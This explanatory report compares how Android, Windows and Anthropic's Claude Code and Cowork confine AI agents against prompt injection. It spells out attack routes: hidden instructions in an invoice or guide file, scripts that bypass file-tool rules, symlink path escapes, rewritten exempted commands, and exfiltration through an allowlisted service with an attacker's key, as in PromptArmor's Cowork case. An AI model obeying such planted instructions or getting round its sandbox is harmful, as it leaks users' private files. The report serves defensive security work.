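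Gruber takes Apple's side. He says Apple sent a team with engineers to Brussels, and that the Commission in effect told it to build the system first and find out afterwards whether it complied. Apple did not want to spend up to two years building it without knowing. Pixel Envy's *Apple's 'Trusted System Agent' Proposal Has Not Actually Been Built* is less forgiving, and argues that the two sides should not be having this much trouble at the proposal stage after nearly four years of the law. Without a published design, outsiders can't tell whether the broker would have checked a rival assistant's actions, as Siri AI's risk evaluation does, or only filtered the data that the assistant could read.

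Apple's security argument has merit, since its own engineers describe the same attacks on Apple's platform. But it also applies to Siri AI, which reads strangers' text and private data together. A rival assistant with weaker protections would increase the risk, and users can't easily judge how strong those protections are. The risk might fall with a rival that processed everything on the device and collected less data.

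The Commission's decision on Android shows what it expects in practice. While the measures were still a draft, Apple objected that they aimed at "open and unfettered access" and would endanger users' privacy and security, as MacRumors' *Apple Defends Google Against EU Proposal to Give AI Rivals Access* (2026) reports. The final decision came on 16 July 2026. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, explains that it requires Google to open 11 features to rival AI services:

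- Six must be open to any app, without certification. They include data from the microphone, the camera and the screen.
- Google may set fair conditions for the other five, including certification by Google or an approved independent body. They include central access to data from apps and the ability to operate apps by simulated taps, which Gemini's screen automation already does.

Google's own services have to meet the same conditions. Users can choose to give a particular service access without certification, an option that Google warns scammers could exploit. Consent and other legal duties apply in every case, so the decision does not grant the nearly unlimited access Apple describes. Apple's concern is still partly justified, because an app can read the screen without anyone certifying that it keeps what it reads secure.

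Bologa proposes testing assistants before they get the restricted features. For example, a tester could give an assistant a malicious meeting invitation, try to make it send data to an unapproved service, and withdraw its calendar permission to see whether it stops. Google's assistant would face the same tests. The tests would produce the kind of evidence Apple has not published for Siri AI. Google has appealed against the decision, and its draft access terms are due on 1 February 2027.

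Apple and the Commission are still talking. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Cook, then Apple's chief executive, discussed the matter by video with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, on 30 June. In November, Siri AI was still unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, although it had worked on Macs there since September, as *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* reports. Opening Siri AI to all developers didn't settle the dispute, because it lets apps work with Apple's assistant but doesn't give rival assistants new access to the iPhone. Apple has given no launch date, but mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* guesses spring 2027.

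## Windows: separate accounts and execution containers for agents

Like programs on any traditional desktop, most Windows programs have ambient authority, so an agent that Alice downloads and opens can read her tax return without a permission prompt. Since late 2025, Microsoft has been building two alternatives. The agent workspace gives an agent its own Windows account, so Alice can share some folders with it and withhold others. Microsoft Execution Containers let a developer list the files and network addresses that a program may use, and Windows is meant to block access to the rest.

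### What an ordinary program can open

A Windows program also passes its account's permissions to any program it starts, as IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains. Many agents work by writing short Python scripts or commands for PowerShell, the Windows command shell. If the hidden text in the invoice takes over the model, the model can write a command that copies the tax return, and PowerShell will run it with Alice's permissions.

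Windows has some older protections, but they were designed for other problems. User Account Control asks for approval when a program tries to make a system-wide change, such as installing a driver, but not when it reads or overwrites Alice's own documents. Controlled folder access, which is off by default, stops unfamiliar programs from changing files in Documents and similar folders, but it doesn't stop them from reading those files and uploading them. Recall, which stores snapshots of the screen, has separate protection.

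Some apps from the Microsoft Store have much less access because they run in an AppContainer, a Windows sandbox for a single program. Each AppContainer has its own identity, and Windows opens a file for the program only if the file's access control list allows both the user and the container. The list on the tax return includes Alice but not her calculator app, so the calculator cannot open the file. These apps normally get Alice's documents through a file picker, as on the iPhone, and must declare that they need internet access before they can connect. Few developers of traditional desktop programs have adopted these limits.

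### An account and a desktop for the agent

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) introduced the agent workspace together with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in ordinary apps. The feature reached Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows, that November. It is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. The setting then applies to everyone who uses the computer.

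With the setting on, Windows can create a separate standard account, without administrator rights, for each agent. The agent runs in its own Windows session, a signed-in desktop with its own windows, while Alice uses hers. OpenSSH similarly moves its network-facing process to an otherwise unused account. But OpenSSH also puts that process in an empty directory, whereas an agent needs to open some of Alice's files to be of much use.

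The separate session limits what the agent can see of Alice's desktop. If she has the tax return open in her accounting program, an agent in the workspace shouldn't be able to read it from her screen, whereas an Android accessibility service could.

The agent can start any app available to all users of the computer, and the app runs under the agent's account. A mail program started this way should open without Alice's mailbox, because Windows programs usually keep saved mail and logins in each user's profile folder. If she signs in to her mail inside the workspace so that the agent can send messages for her, she removes that protection.

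A separate account also lets Windows attribute a changed file to the agent instead of to Alice, and Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) sets the goal of a tamper-evident audit log. Microsoft also says the workspace rests on security boundaries that it will defend under its usual servicing criteria, the rules for which flaws it patches. A way for an agent to break out should therefore count as a vulnerability. None of this prevents an agent from doing harm with files it has permission to use.

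### How Windows decides on one file

When a program asks to open a file, Windows compares the program's access token with the file's access control list. The token records the account the program runs under and the groups that account belongs to. Each entry on the list allows or denies particular kinds of access to one account or group. Windows reads the entries in order until it has found permission for everything the program requested, or until an entry denies some of it. If the list ends first, Windows refuses the request.

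Suppose the agent asks to read and write three files:

1. **Alice's tax return in Documents.** If Alice has agreed to share the folder, its list has an entry for the agent's account with read and write access, and the files inside normally inherit that entry. Windows opens the tax return. Without her consent there is no such entry, so Windows refuses.
2. **A letter in a folder called Private, which Alice made next to Documents in her profile.** The list there normally names Alice, the administrators and the operating system itself. The agent's account is none of these, and Windows refuses.
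3. **A leaflet in the computer's public folder.** The list admits everyone who has an account on the computer. The agent has one, so Windows opens the leaflet and doesn't ask Alice.

The agent can open Documents without having access to the profile folder that contains it, because Windows normally checks the access control list of the requested item and not those of the folders above it.

In the second case, Windows protects Alice's folder better than the Mac does. On the Mac, an unsandboxed assistant can probably open a folder that she made beside the standard ones, but an agent in the Windows agent workspace can't unless she shares it. However, a folder that she makes directly on the C: drive, outside her profile, usually inherits permission for every signed-in account to read and change its contents. The agent could therefore read or change a tax return in C:\Taxes without a prompt, and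 the agent's file settings wouldn't prevent this.

### One consent for six folders

Copilot and similar apps can request access to six folders while they run in the workspace: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, in November 2025, turning the feature on gave agents read and write access to all six. Users could limit that access only by turning the feature off.

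Microsoft changed this in December, from preview build 26100.7344 onwards. Windows now asks for consent by default when an agent wants files from these folders, and each agent has its own settings page with three choices:

- **Allow always:** the agent can use the six folders whenever it needs to.
- **Ask every time:** Windows asks Alice when the agent needs access.
- **Never allow:** Windows refuses the request.

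Alice can now set file access separately for each agent, so giving access to an agent that sorts her photos doesn't give it to another. However, each approval still covers all six folders, so she can't allow access to Downloads but not Documents. She also can't let an agent read files without letting it write to them. Microsoft doesn't specify how long an approval lasts under "Ask every time", so it is unclear whether an agent would have to ask again for a second file in the same task.

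In the invoice test, this grouping lets a single click give the agent both untrusted text and private data, because files from strangers usually arrive in Downloads and many people keep their tax returns in Documents. If the agent can also send data out, it meets all three of Willison's conditions. Microsoft describes no limit on the network addresses an agent can reach from the workspace.

Microsoft warns of cross-prompt injection, in which "malicious content embedded in UI elements or documents can override agent instructions", and lists data theft and malware installation as possible results. It advises users to read about the security implications before they turn the feature on, which is a lot to expect of people who only want help with paperwork.

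The wide consent gives an agent permanent write access to six folders, which conflicts with Microsoft's principle that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". The December change partly addresses this, since turning on the feature no longer opens the folders to every agent. Microsoft has also promised more granular controls before general release, but the six-folder consent was still in its documentation in June 2026.

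Alice may already be able to use access lists to control the agent's access more finely than the consent screen allows. According to Microsoft, she can share files with an agent's account as she would with a relative who uses the same computer. She could choose "Never allow" for the six folders and then share one Paperwork folder with the agent, read-only, through the folder's properties. The agent could then read the invoice but not overwrite it. Few people will set this up by hand.

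Copilot Actions has a second layer that lets Alice watch its progress and take over, and Microsoft says it "may" ask for approval before a sensitive step. Microsoft does not list steps that always require approval.

### Connectors and the on-device registry

Agent connectors, the Windows counterpart to Android's AppFunctions, are Model Context Protocol servers. An app's developer builds a connector and registers it in the Windows On-Device Registry, where agents can find the tools it offers.

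In Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025), the company set out what a connector must satisfy to appear in the registry:

1. The developer signs the code, so that Windows can tell whose it is and Microsoft can revoke it.
2. The definitions of its tools cannot change while it runs.
3. Its interfaces undergo security testing.
4. It has a package identity, a fixed name that Windows can attach rules to.
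5. It declares the privileges it needs.

The second rule deals with tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains instructions for the model. If a connector's descriptions can change, it could look harmless when Alice approves it and contain such instructions a week later.

Since the December preview, Windows has by default also run registered connectors inside the agent workspace and required the user's permission before an agent can use them. A connector for Alice's accounting program should therefore have only the agent's file permissions. An Android app function, by contrast, runs inside the accounting app and can open the app's private directory. If a connector signs in to an online service with Alice's password, its access there depends on what the service lets her do.

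These rules apply to the connector, not the content it returns. A non-malicious mail connector that has been signed and tested will still deliver a stranger's message to the model word for word. If the same agent has a connector that sends files, an attacker can hide instructions in the message to try to make the agent use it.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

The agent workspace is for an agent that works like a second person at the computer. A coding agent that runs hundreds of small commands needs something lighter. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) announced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a layer that runs a program under a policy its developer declares. The policy specifies which files the program may read, which it may change, and what network access it has. It can also restrict the clipboard and the display.

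An outside analysis by Origin describes the core of MXC as a single program that reads the policy and the command to run, picks a type of container, and translates the policy into controls the operating system already has. The program then runs the command and returns the output. Most of MXC's protection therefore comes from the underlying sandbox.

There are four types of container:

- **Process containers** are the lightest. On Windows they use mechanisms based on AppContainer, according to IlSoftware.it. The contained program stays in Alice's environment but loses access to the files and network addresses outside the policy.
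- **Session containers** give the agent a separate account and session, much like the agent workspace. They suit long tasks and agents that need a desktop.
- **Linux containers** run on the Windows Subsystem for Linux, for agents built around Linux tools.
- **Micro-virtual machines** use the processor's virtualisation hardware to keep the contained program apart from Windows.

A process container shares the Windows kernel with everything else on the computer, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape. A micro-virtual machine adds isolation through a hypervisor, a small layer beneath the operating system. Microsoft wants this option because research shows language models getting better at escaping from sandboxes. The added isolation doesn't protect files shared with the micro-virtual machine. If the policy shares Documents, even a model that stays inside the micro-virtual machine can read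 a tax return stored there.

Microsoft's *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026) explains why the policy has to sit outside the agent. In its example, a coding agent is updating a website and is allowed to read the live server's settings to learn how the site runs. Even without a malicious instruction, the agent could decide that changing those settings is the quickest solution, and break the site. A read-only entry in the policy is meant to block the change whatever led the agent to attempt it.

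### A short policy, line by line

Microsoft published a sample in the public MXC code. It runs a one-line Python program that prints a greeting, and its policy has these settings:

| **Setting** | **Effect** |
|---|---|
| `readonlyPaths: tools.readonlyPaths` | The program can read the folders that hold the computer's programming tools, such as Python, but cannot change them. |
| `readwritePaths: temp.readwritePaths` | It can create and change files only in folders for temporary files. |
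| `network: { allowOutbound: false }` | It cannot open connections to other computers. |
| `timeoutMs: 30_000` | It has to finish within 30 seconds. |

This policy does not need to mention the tax return, because the agent is meant to have no access to anything outside the two path lists.

In June, though, Windows could not yet carry out the third setting. The documentation listed blocking outbound connections, filtering them by address, and forbidding specific paths as unsupported on Windows. It also warned that some generated policies were too permissive and that nobody should treat any MXC profile as a security boundary yet. Microsoft made a stronger promise for the agent workspace. The October release presents network destinations as something a policy controls. Developers who depend on that control should still test it on the version of Windows their users have, because a policy can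 contain a line that Windows doesn't enforce.

The developer's code builds the policy when it starts the container, which is useful for an invoice assistant. Once Alice has picked the invoice, the assistant can copy it to an empty folder and start a container that can read only that folder and the tools it needs. The result is close to a file grant on a phone. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the difficulty of listing an agent's permissions before anyone knows the task. This approach avoids that difficulty because Alice has already chosen the file when the code builds the policy.

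### Which part of the agent is inside

A developer can use MXC to contain a single tool, the code a model writes, or the entire agent. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an agent that stays in the user's session while its tool calls and code can run in containers. This is convenient for programmers, but anything outside the containers keeps the user's authority.

An agent might run every PowerShell command in a narrow container but read documents with a built-in function that runs outside it. The hidden text in the invoice can then make the model call that function with the path of the tax return, and Windows opens the file because the request comes from a program running as Alice. GitHub's sandbox for its Copilot programming assistant had a similar limit when it entered public preview. It confined the shell commands that Copilot started, but tool servers had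 separate controls.

Containing the entire agent closes that gap, but when the model runs on a server, the container needs a network connection to reach it. A policy that permits only the model provider's address would block a direct upload to an attacker's server, if Windows enforces the address filter. The data could still leave through the provider's service if that service fetches web pages for the model.

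### What has shipped, and who uses it

GitHub's Copilot command-line tool was among the first to adopt process containers. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026), OpenClaw, which encourages Mac users to grant Full Disk Access, had also begun to use MXC on Windows by July. Nvidia had built MXC into OpenShell, its software for running autonomous agents. The developers of Hermes Agent planned to adopt it too, and Microsoft named Manus and OpenAI as partners.

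MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that support at that point included OpenAI's Codex, Copilot and OpenShell, and that Anthropic was among the companies expected to join. The micro-virtual machines were still experimental, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*.

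The release has three modes that help developers find out which permissions a program needs. Enforcement mode blocks whatever the policy doesn't allow. Learning mode blocks the same operations and records them in a report. Permissive mode records them but allows them, although the computer's other protections still apply. Clubic notes that the reports cover only process containers on Windows.

Permissive mode does not contain an agent, so a developer who ships one with the mode switched on will at best have a record of any theft. Developers also need to review the reports carefully. If an agent read a hostile document during testing, the list of refused files will include the ones the attacker wanted, and approving the whole list will give the agent access to them.

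Microsoft plans to add some controls for companies later. Administrators will be able to use Intune, its service for managing a company's computers, to limit process containers regardless of what the developer allowed. Microsoft also plans to use Entra, its identity service, to help separate an agent's activity from an employee's. Alice has no administrator at home, so she depends on each agent's developer to use MXC and write a narrow policy.

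### The Mark of the Web

Windows has its own provenance mark, usually called the Mark of the Web. When a browser or mail program saves a file from the internet, it normally attaches a hidden piece of text named Zone.Identifier, which gives the file's security zone as a number (3 for the internet) and often includes the web address the file came from.

Microsoft Office restricts what marked files can do. Word opens a marked document in Protected View, a restricted read-only mode, and by default Office blocks macros (small programs stored inside a document) in files from the internet. Macros had been a common way to attack people through documents. A similar rule could remove an agent's sending tools as soon as it reads a marked invoice.

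Microsoft's descriptions of the agent workspace and of MXC include no such rule. Consent for the workspace applies equally to every file in the six folders, and an MXC policy sorts files by path and has no setting for where they came from. As on the Mac, a developer who wants the rule has to write it, and it works only if the file still has the mark.

The mark is often missing. It depends on NTFS, the usual Windows file system, so it disappears when Alice copies the invoice to a USB stick that uses a different file system. Some archive programs don't copy the mark to the files they unpack, and a messaging app may never have added it. An agent with write access to Downloads can also erase the mark, so code outside the agent's control would have to read it before the model sees the file. Like its counterparts on Android and the Mac, the mark doesn't identify the file's author.

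Microsoft says its antivirus program, Defender, also scans for prompt injection in real time, including on home computers. The company gives no success rate.

### Running the invoice test

In this example, Alice has saved the invoice in Downloads and the tax return in Documents. The first agent is an ordinary desktop program. The second runs in the agent workspace, and Alice has agreed to share the six folders. The third runs all its tools in a process container. The container can read the invoice and the programs it needs, can write only temporary files, and cannot make connections. A small program outside the container sends the invoice's text to the model and displays the answer as plain text, and the model cannot make it do anything else. The third column shows what happens if Windows enforces every line of the policy.

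| | Alice's own account | Agent workspace | Narrow container |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What else can it read?** | Nearly everything Alice can read | The six folders, public folders, and whatever its connectors return | Its tools and temporary files |
| **What can it change?** | Nearly everything Alice can change | Files in the six folders and in open shared folders | Its temporary files |
| **What can it send?** | Anything it can read | Anything it can read, if it has a network connection or a tool for sending | The invoice's text, to the model's provider only |
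| **Who decides on file access?** | Alice, by starting the program | Alice, once for all six folders or each time the agent asks | Alice, by picking the invoice; the developer's policy excludes the rest |

When Alice hands over the invoice, either agent can find the tax return, upload it and overwrite the original. The second agent can do this because she consented to it reading and writing in Documents. Because it runs in the workspace, though, it cannot open the mail stored in her profile or the private folder next to Documents, and the log should show that the agent's account changed the file. If she backs up Documents to OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, she can probably restore the earlier version of the return.

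The third agent fails at the first step because the container cannot access the tax return and the model has no other way to request it.

If Alice asks for help with her paperwork without naming a file, the first agent can still search her whole profile. The second has to ask for access to the six folders if she hasn't already allowed it. As on the Mac, she will probably agree, and the Windows prompt offers no narrower choice.

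The narrow container cannot do this task because nobody has specified which file to read. The developer could add Downloads to the policy as a read-only folder. The agent could then find the invoice but still couldn't open the tax return in Documents or change either file. It could also read everything else Alice has downloaded, which may include bank statements and payslips. With outgoing connections blocked, the hidden text could make the agent include figures from those files in its answer on Alice's screen, but the agent couldn't send them to the stranger.

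## Claude Code and Claude Cowork: a command sandbox and a virtual machine

With Microsoft's containers, a developer can confine a single tool or a whole agent. Anthropic has tried both approaches in its desktop products. Claude Code, its programming assistant, runs each of the model's commands in a sandbox and the rest of the program outside it. Claude Cowork, its agent for office work such as sorting files and writing reports, launched in January 2026. At launch, the entire agent ran inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic later moved parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine, and since October it has run most new tasks on its own servers.

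### From approval prompts to a sandbox

Claude Code reads and edits files in a project folder on the user's computer and runs commands in a shell, the program that carries out typed commands. At launch, the model could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this was workable because the typical user was a programmer who could judge what a command would do.

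Users approved about 93 per cent of the prompts, and Anthropic concluded that people became less attentive to each prompt as they saw more of them. The approval rate doesn't prove this by itself, because most commands in ordinary programming are harmless. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because few of them refused a clearly dangerous command.

Anthropic added a sandbox in which the operating system confines commands, so that they can run without a permission prompt. The number of prompts fell by 84 per cent, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops. Anthropic also built auto mode, which uses a classifier (a model that checks the agent's actions). The classifier blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands and misses about 17 per cent of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside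 a sandbox.

An internal test in February 2026 showed why the sandbox matters. An Anthropic researcher emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included reading a file of cloud credentials and sending them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Checking the action against the user's wishes would not have helped, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections could have stopped the theft.

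Attacks hidden in documents succeed less often. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company, single injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 5 to 6 per cent after 100 adaptive attempts. An attacker who can send Alice many invoices therefore has a better chance of success than one who can send only one.

### What a sandboxed command can read and change

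The command sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation, so Alice has to turn it on. On a Mac it uses Seatbelt, the framework that also enforces the sandbox for App Store apps. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, an open-source tool that starts a program with a restricted view of the file system. On Windows, Claude Code can sandbox commands only when it runs inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux, and otherwise runs them without a sandbox.

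The operating system applies the limits to each command and to every program that the command starts. If the hidden text in the invoice makes the model write a Python script, the script has the same limits as the command that launched it. By default, these are:

- **Writing:** the folder where Alice started Claude Code, its subfolders, any other folders she has added, and a folder for temporary files.
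- **Reading:** nearly the whole computer.

The wide read access suits programming, because compilers and software libraries are scattered across the disk. It also lets a sandboxed command read Alice's tax return and any login keys she stores in files, access that a phone would block by default. She can add those locations to a list of blocked paths, or turn on a setting that blocks commands from her home folder except for the folders she is working in.

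On Linux, if bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default. A separate setting prevents Claude Code from starting in that case. Anthropic intends the setting for companies that require the sandbox, but anyone who relies on the sandbox for protection needs it.

### How a command reaches the network

A sandboxed command has no direct connection to the internet. It has to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on network traffic:

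1. The command asks the proxy to connect it to a named host, such as a site that distributes software.
2. The proxy looks for the name on an allowlist, which is a list of permitted addresses. The list starts empty.
3. If the name is missing, the command waits while Alice decides. She can allow the host for this session or permanently. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the hosts a command needs. In strict mode, the proxy refuses every host that isn't on the list.

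The proxy is a broker for connections, and by default it checks only the host name. The connection is encrypted, so the proxy can't read what the command sends. If Alice has allowed GitHub, a command could send her files to an attacker's GitHub account. The command also supplies the host name, and Anthropic warns that some techniques can disguise a connection to a forbidden host as one to a permitted host. A company can replace the built-in proxy with one that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

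The file limits and the network limits depend on each other. According to Anthropic's announcement of the sandbox, an agent with unrestricted network access could steal whatever it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

### Why a rule on the file tool is not enough

Claude Code can open a file with its built-in Read, Edit and Write tools or by running a shell command. According to a guide from the University of Vermont, a control on one of these paths does not automatically cover the other.

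Suppose Alice adds a rule that forbids the Read tool to open her tax return, and leaves the sandbox off. Claude Code checks this rule before the tool runs and blocks the read. The hidden text can then make the model write a short Python script that opens the file. If the script runs, it runs under Alice's account, so the operating system lets it open the return. Claude Code may ask her to approve the command first, but the command shown in the prompt may not mention the tax return.

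Alice could also make the reverse mistake. If she blocks the file only in the sandbox settings, the script can't read it but the Read tool still can, because the sandbox surrounds only shell commands. The safest choice is a rule that denies the Read tool access to the file, with the sandbox turned on. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code merges the paths in such rules into the sandbox's configuration, so one rule blocks both the Read tool and the script.

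| **Alice's settings** | **Can the Read tool open the tax return?** | **Can a script open it?** |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against the Read tool, sandbox off | No | Yes |
| Sandbox rule only | Yes | No |
| Rule against the Read tool, sandbox on | No | No |

The network allowlist has the same gap. It limits commands but not WebFetch, the built-in tool for opening web pages, which has separate permission rules. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists other parts of a session that run outside the sandbox with no limits of their own, including local Model Context Protocol servers, which provide extra tools, and hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments. When Claude operates other apps by clicking and typing, it works on Alice's real desktop, although she has to approve each app.

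### Commands that leave the sandbox

Some programs don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so Alice can list commands that should always run outside it. The model can also retry a failed command without the sandbox, usually after Alice or the classifier approves.

Both exceptions can undo the protection. If Alice has a standing rule that allows a download program, the program can also be retried outside the sandbox without a prompt. If she exempts a command that runs a script in the project folder, the model can rewrite the script and then run it with her full authority. She can turn off retries, but the commands she has exempted still run outside the sandbox.

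Programmers who want to leave Claude Code unattended can isolate the entire program. Anthropic offers its sandbox as a separate tool, still a research preview, which can wrap Claude Code along with its file tools, hooks and local servers. A container or a virtual machine can also isolate the program but takes more setup. None of these options keeps a file's text on the computer once Claude has read it, because the conversation still goes to the model's provider.

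OpenAI's Codex, a rival programming agent, turns its command sandbox on by default and denies commands network access unless the user allows it. It also uses Seatbelt on a Mac. For Linux, OpenAI originally chose Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a program give up access to parts of the file system for itself and everything it starts afterwards. Bubblewrap can hide a folder from a command, while Landlock leaves the folder visible but has the kernel refuse to open the files in it.

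### Protecting the files that configure the agent

Claude Code stores its settings in ordinary files, some of them in the project folder, where sandboxed commands can write. If a command could edit those files, the hidden text in an invoice could still have an effect after the conversation ends. It might make a command grant itself more permissions or add a hook that runs outside the sandbox.

The sandbox therefore blocks writes to Claude Code's settings, hooks and list of tool servers, even inside folders that are otherwise writable. It also blocks writes to files that other programs run automatically, such as the startup files of Alice's shell. Alice can't exempt individual files, and she can remove the protection only by turning off file isolation completely.

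On Linux, Anthropic's separate sandbox tool builds its list of protected files only once, at launch, so the list doesn't cover projects that the agent downloads or creates later. Anthropic advises users to review anything new after an unattended run.

Settings that come from outside are also dangerous. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, a user downloaded someone else's project, and its settings file contained a hook. Claude Code read the settings at startup and ran the hook before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such files.

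Write protection can't cover everything an agent loads at startup, because some files hold notes that the agent is supposed to update. An instruction saved there returns in every later session, like the one in Siri AI's timer label. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more memory between sessions.

### Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic assumed that people who use Cowork for office work would be less able than programmers to judge a shell command, so it wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. In the first version, the whole agent ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own Linux kernel, file system and processes. The virtual machine could access only two of the computer's folders, the one the user had chosen and Claude's configuration folder. Passwords stayed outside the virtual machine in the computer's own password store.

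In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it, and a persuasive injection or a careless click can lead that process to make an exception. The first version of Cowork had no component with the authority to make exceptions. If the hidden text contained an instruction to read a tax return in another folder, the agent could neither find the file nor get permission to open it.

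The drawback was that Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside. This is the program that sends the conversation to the model and carries out the model's tool calls. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes how it divides a local session now:

- **Outside the virtual machine:** the conversation, the tools that read and write files in connected folders, web fetches, and local tool servers.
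- **Inside the virtual machine:** shell commands and any code that Claude writes.

Anthropic says the move had little effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code. That is true of a Python script, but the file tools now run on Alice's computer, where an ordinary application has to check that they stay within the connected folders. A mistake in that check might now expose a file that the virtual machine doesn't contain, which could not happen before. A local tool server isn't confined to those folders, since it runs with the same permissions as any other program Alice installs. A local Cowork session therefore resembles Claude Code with a stronger barrier around its commands.

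Because the virtual machine is isolated, the security software that companies often use to watch for suspicious programs can't inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect activity logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

### Three ways to share a folder

For folders it shares with the virtual machine, Anthropic has three modes:

- **Read-only:** the agent can read the files but can't change them.
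- **Read-write:** the agent can also create, change and delete files.
- **Read-write without deletion:** the agent can create and change files but can't delete them.

Read-only access is enough to find the total on an invoice, and it prevents the hidden text from damaging anything in the folder. The agent needs one of the other modes to rename scanned letters or fill in a spreadsheet. These choices allow finer control than the single consent in the Windows agent workspace.

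The third mode protects less than its name may suggest, because an agent that can write to the tax return can replace its contents with a blank page, which loses as much as deleting the file would. Cowork's prompts have a similar gap. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Cowork always asks before permanently deleting a file, even when the user has turned off all other approvals, but Anthropic makes no such promise about overwriting one. A backup lets Alice recover the file in both cases.

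No mode limits what the agent does with the text it reads. To keep the tax return from an attacker, Alice has to leave it out of the shared folder or block the ways the agent can send it.

### Symbolic links and path checks

A folder limit works only if the program that enforces it checks the right location. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file or folder. When a program opens the link, the operating system normally follows it to the target.

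Suppose Alice shares a folder called Paperwork, and it contains a link named "2025" that points to her Documents folder. The agent asks to open the tax return in Paperwork/2025. If the access check only tests whether the written path begins with Paperwork, it approves the request. The operating system then follows the link and opens the file in Documents, which Alice never shared.

The program should first resolve the link to find the real location, then check whether that location is inside the shared folder. In this example, the real path begins with Documents, so the check fails. The program should also make sure it opens the same file it checked, because another program could replace the link between the check and the opening.

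The danger is greatest for components that run outside the virtual machine. A file tool on Alice's computer would follow the link to her real Documents folder, while a script inside the virtual machine would look for the target in the virtual machine's own file system, which doesn't contain that folder.

If a link appears in place of one of Claude Code's protected settings files, the command sandbox also blocks writes to the file it points to, starting with the next command. Otherwise, a command could change the settings by writing to that file directly.

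### A trusted address and a stranger's account

Two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a preview in January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed how a document could make Cowork leak files. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connects a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a file found online. The file is presented as a guide for Claude on analysing such documents, but it contains hidden instructions. When the user asks for an analysis, the instructions make Claude upload one of the confidential files to the attacker's account. In the demonstration, that file contained financial figures and partial social security numbers.

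The virtual machine blocked connections to nearly every address, but it had to allow Anthropic's own service, which accepts file uploads from any customer. The hidden instructions included a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, so the upload went through a permitted address to the attacker's account. No step required the user's approval.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for this demonstration. In a separate test, it got Opus 4.5, a stronger model, to leak customer records in the same way. Newer models might refuse more often, but the flaw was in the network rule, so it existed whichever model Cowork used.

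According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in Anthropic's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. In *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, The Decoder notes that Anthropic had boasted of building Cowork in a week and a half, and asks whether security had received enough attention.

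At the time, Anthropic left much of the responsibility with users. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic advised them to be careful about sharing sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and agreed with Willison that ordinary users can't be expected to recognise an injection. In this case, they would have had to notice one upload among the agent's routine steps.

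### An allowlist grants more than an address

Anthropic gave its own account in May, attributing the discovery to an outside report without naming PromptArmor. But Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, a note on Anthropic's post of the same name, connects the account to the case he had covered earlier.

Anthropic writes that it now regards each allowlist entry as granting everything a program can do at that address, whereas it had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It had allowed its own service so that Cowork could reach the model, but this also allowed uploads to any customer's account.

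The flaw resembles the one in Hardy's compiler story. Cowork's proxy checked the destination of the upload but not whose account would receive it.

The remedy was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service. Each Cowork session has its own token, a temporary credential, and the proxy passes on only requests that carry it, so it rejects requests with an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, since that could provide another way out.

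Anthropic placed this check in the virtual machine because its servers could not perform it. They cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's software, and the attacker's key was valid. However, hostile code that gained complete control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with a proxy running there. Four of the six mechanisms that isolate the virtual machine share this weakness because they depend on its Linux kernel. The other two are outside the virtual machine and would still work.

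Any site that serves many people, such as a file-sharing site, an email service or a code repository, can carry data to a stranger, so a safe rule has to specify the account or the operation as well as the site. Anthropic's fix does this for its own service. If Alice allows another company's site, she gets no such check unless someone builds one.

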